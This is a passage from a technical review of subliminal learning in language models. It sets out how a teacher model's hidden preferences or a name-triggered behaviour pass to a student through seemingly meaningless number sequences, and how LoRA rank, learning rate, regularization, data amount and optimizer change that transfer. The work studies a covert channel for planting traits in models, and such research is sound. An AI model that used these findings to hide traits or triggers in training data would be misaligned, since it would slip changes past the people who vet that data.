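Li and colleagues later relax the last assumption by summing over many teacher steps. The gradients then come from different weights and other training examples contribute, so the matrix is no longer exactly positive semidefinite. But Li and colleagues argue that a positive semidefinite part remains. They still make the other two assumptions, which hold best in lazy training, and the guarantee weakens if the teacher or student learns new features.

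The theory also differs from most experiments on language models, in which a prompt gives the teacher its trait and the teacher's weights don't change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to close this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a bias, so a prompted teacher behaves roughly as if its weights had changed.

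### Is a shared start necessary?

The theorem guarantees nothing for models with different starting points, but it does not rule out transfer between them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested for such transfer using versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. It counted the students that favored the target animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

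| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student started from the same weights, but it also occurred when they didn't. Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers independently at the teacher's frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained, compared with 5–36% in OLMo models.

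### A screen computed before training

The theorem suggests a way to predict transfer without training the student. Madl calculates the student's first update on the imitation task and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely its direction matches that of the teacher's total weight change.

Madl tested this screen on the toy digit network with 54 kinds of noise images. The rank correlation between the cosine and the student's final accuracy on digits was about 0.95. The size of the update was a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.36. Madl also made predictions for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. Madl had expected one of these, which contained only fine detail, to transfer little, but the screen predicted an accuracy of 0.815 and the student reached 0.825.

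Madl explains the screen with a linear approximation, in which the first update is approximately JᵀJΔ, averaged over the noise images. The cosine between this approximation and the actual update was 0.98 for teachers that had moved only a little. It fell to 0.87 as teachers moved further, which Madl attributes to training leaving the lazy regime. The screen uses the actual update, so it doesn't fail as soon as the approximation does, but there is less reason to trust it for long fine-tuning runs. The strong correlation also comes from a small network built for this purpose, whereas a similar gradient comparison predicted almost nothing in Lee and colleagues' language models.

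### Transfer at different LoRA ranks

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 sequences for each data set. Transfer rose with LoRA rank, then fell, and vanished under full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of answers that named the target animal:

| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
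|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

The cat preference transferred better than the wolf preference at rank 8 but worse at rank 32, so a researcher who tested only one of these ranks would miss the reversal.

Nief and colleagues report in their appendix that they set α = r, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 1, and used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0002. The appendix lists no separate rate for full fine-tuning. Even with the multiplier and learning rate fixed, the size of the training steps changes with rank. Under the LoRA scaling rules of Chen and colleagues, steps in this setup are about 64 times as large at rank 512 as at rank 8, and the best learning rate at rank 512 should be about 8 times lower. The sweep therefore mixed the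 effect of rank with that of a poorly chosen learning rate.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues separated the effects of rank and learning rate. They first reproduced the rise and fall in transfer using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rise disappeared but the fall at high ranks remained. Low ranks had shown little transfer because they needed a much higher rate, and at that rate they transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning.

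Tuning the learning rate also reversed some negative results. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of a preference for dolphins at any rank, and Blank and colleagues saw none for rabbits or frogs. All three preferences transferred to rank-1 students with a tuned learning rate.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer among students that still wrote coherently, so their curves show how much transfer is possible rather than how much a typical developer would get. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on unseen number sequences, the cat and dolphin preferences still transferred best at low ranks, but the owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank.

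### Regularization and the amount of data

Feng and colleagues propose that low rank strengthens transfer by acting as regularization, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data. If so, other forms of regularization should have a similar effect. They tested this by adding a penalty that shrinks the LoRA weights when training high-rank students on 10,000 sequences. In single runs at rank 128, the share of answers naming the cat rose from 0% without a penalty to 78% with an L2 penalty (equivalent to weight decay). The penalized update acted mostly in one direction, much like a rank-1 update.

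More data also helped, provided it was new. With 500,000 different sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. In high-rank students, it transferred less strongly after 40 passes over 10,000 sequences than after two passes over 25,800 sequences.

Sampling noise is a possible reason, which Feng and colleagues do not discuss. The theorem assumes that the student sees the teacher's outputs, which for a language model are probabilities, but a number sequence is only a sample from them. The average gradient over many samples pulls the student toward the teacher, while the random choice of numbers adds noise. With N independent sequences, the noise shrinks as 1/√N, so going from 10,000 to 500,000 sequences reduces it about sevenfold. Repeating the same sequences does not reduce it. A low rank may help by limiting the directions in which the noise can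 change the model.

Experiments in which students learn directly from probabilities fit this explanation. In Tang and colleagues' version, a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. The explanation would also explain why the skill of predicting a random network transferred through the teacher's probabilities but not through its sampled tokens.

Stronger regularization does not always increase transfer. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which the teacher answers in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. This conditional behavior transferred best at LoRA ranks 3 to 8 and less well at ranks 1 and 2, probably because it needs more than one direction. Full fine-tuning did not transfer it at any learning rate, even though it matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as LoRA did. In the toy digit network,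 transfer peaked at ranks 8 to 64.

Penalties also raised transfer much less under full fine-tuning than under high-rank LoRA. Feng and colleagues tested this with a teacher that favored Catholicism and answered ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers. Penalizing distance from the starting weights raised transfer under full fine-tuning from 14% to only about 20%. This matches Drake and Eberstadt's result with a distance penalty in their work on emergent misalignment.

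### The disagreement over SGD

Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. In their tests, plain SGD failed to pass on the trait even when it reached the same training loss as Adam. They traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients dominated the SGD updates and masked the weak signal from the teacher.

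Nief and colleagues found that SGD and Muon transferred preferences about as well as AdamW. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt, in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), also transferred a preference with SGD after enough tuning, but their teacher got its preference from a trained steering vector instead of a prompt.

Feng and colleagues' data experiments explain much of the conflict. After 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student trained with SGD had acquired the cat preference from 100,000 different sequences, but not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. With AdamW, the student did acquire it from the repeated data. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 sequences, so their negative result is consistent with the SGD finding. Nief and colleagues' positive result is harder to explain, because their standard data sets also contained 10,000 sequences.

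SGD also needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW. Feng and colleagues used 3 for SGD and 0.0002 for AdamW, so a search near the usual AdamW values would miss the rate that SGD needs. AdamW's advantage reversed in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain SGD but not with AdamW at any of eight learning rates. An adaptive optimizer therefore makes transfer easier in some setups but is not required.

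### Is "LoRA artifact" too strong?

If subliminal learning were an artifact of LoRA, it would not occur when all the weights train. It does occur in the toy digit network, where Blank and colleagues reproduced it with full training and plain SGD. The results for language models depend on the teacher and the amount of data:

| Study | How the teacher got its trait | Different sequences | Transfer under full fine-tuning |
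|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompt | 10,000 | None |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompt | 10,000 | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompt | 25,800 | Almost none |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompt | 500,000 | Strong |
| *Subliminal Steering* | Steering vector | 10,000 | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Steering vector | 10,000 | Yes, but weaker than LoRA for two of three animals |
| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | 100,000 | Yes, but weaker than LoRA |

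The negative results all come from prompted teachers and fairly small data sets. Full fine-tuning passed on a trait when the student trained on far more data or when the trait came from a steering vector. The comparison in the last row also favored LoRA, which trained for 10 passes over the data, while full fine-tuning trained for 3.

Calling the transfer a "LoRA artifact" is too strong. Transfer rose from low to middle ranks because every rank used the same learning rate, and the absence of transfer under full fine-tuning depended on the data and the teacher. But Nief and colleagues were right that LoRA makes a large difference in the setup they studied. At 25,800 sequences, Feng and colleagues found little transfer at rank 256 or under full fine-tuning at any learning rate, so poor tuning alone doesn't explain the gap.

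Their finding that transfer depends on context also still holds. The rank-32 student that named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it was trained with. When they used a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, even a rank-2 student reached 61.0%, compared with 1.0% under the default Qwen prompt. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results do not show whether tuning the learning rate would make the preference less dependent on context.
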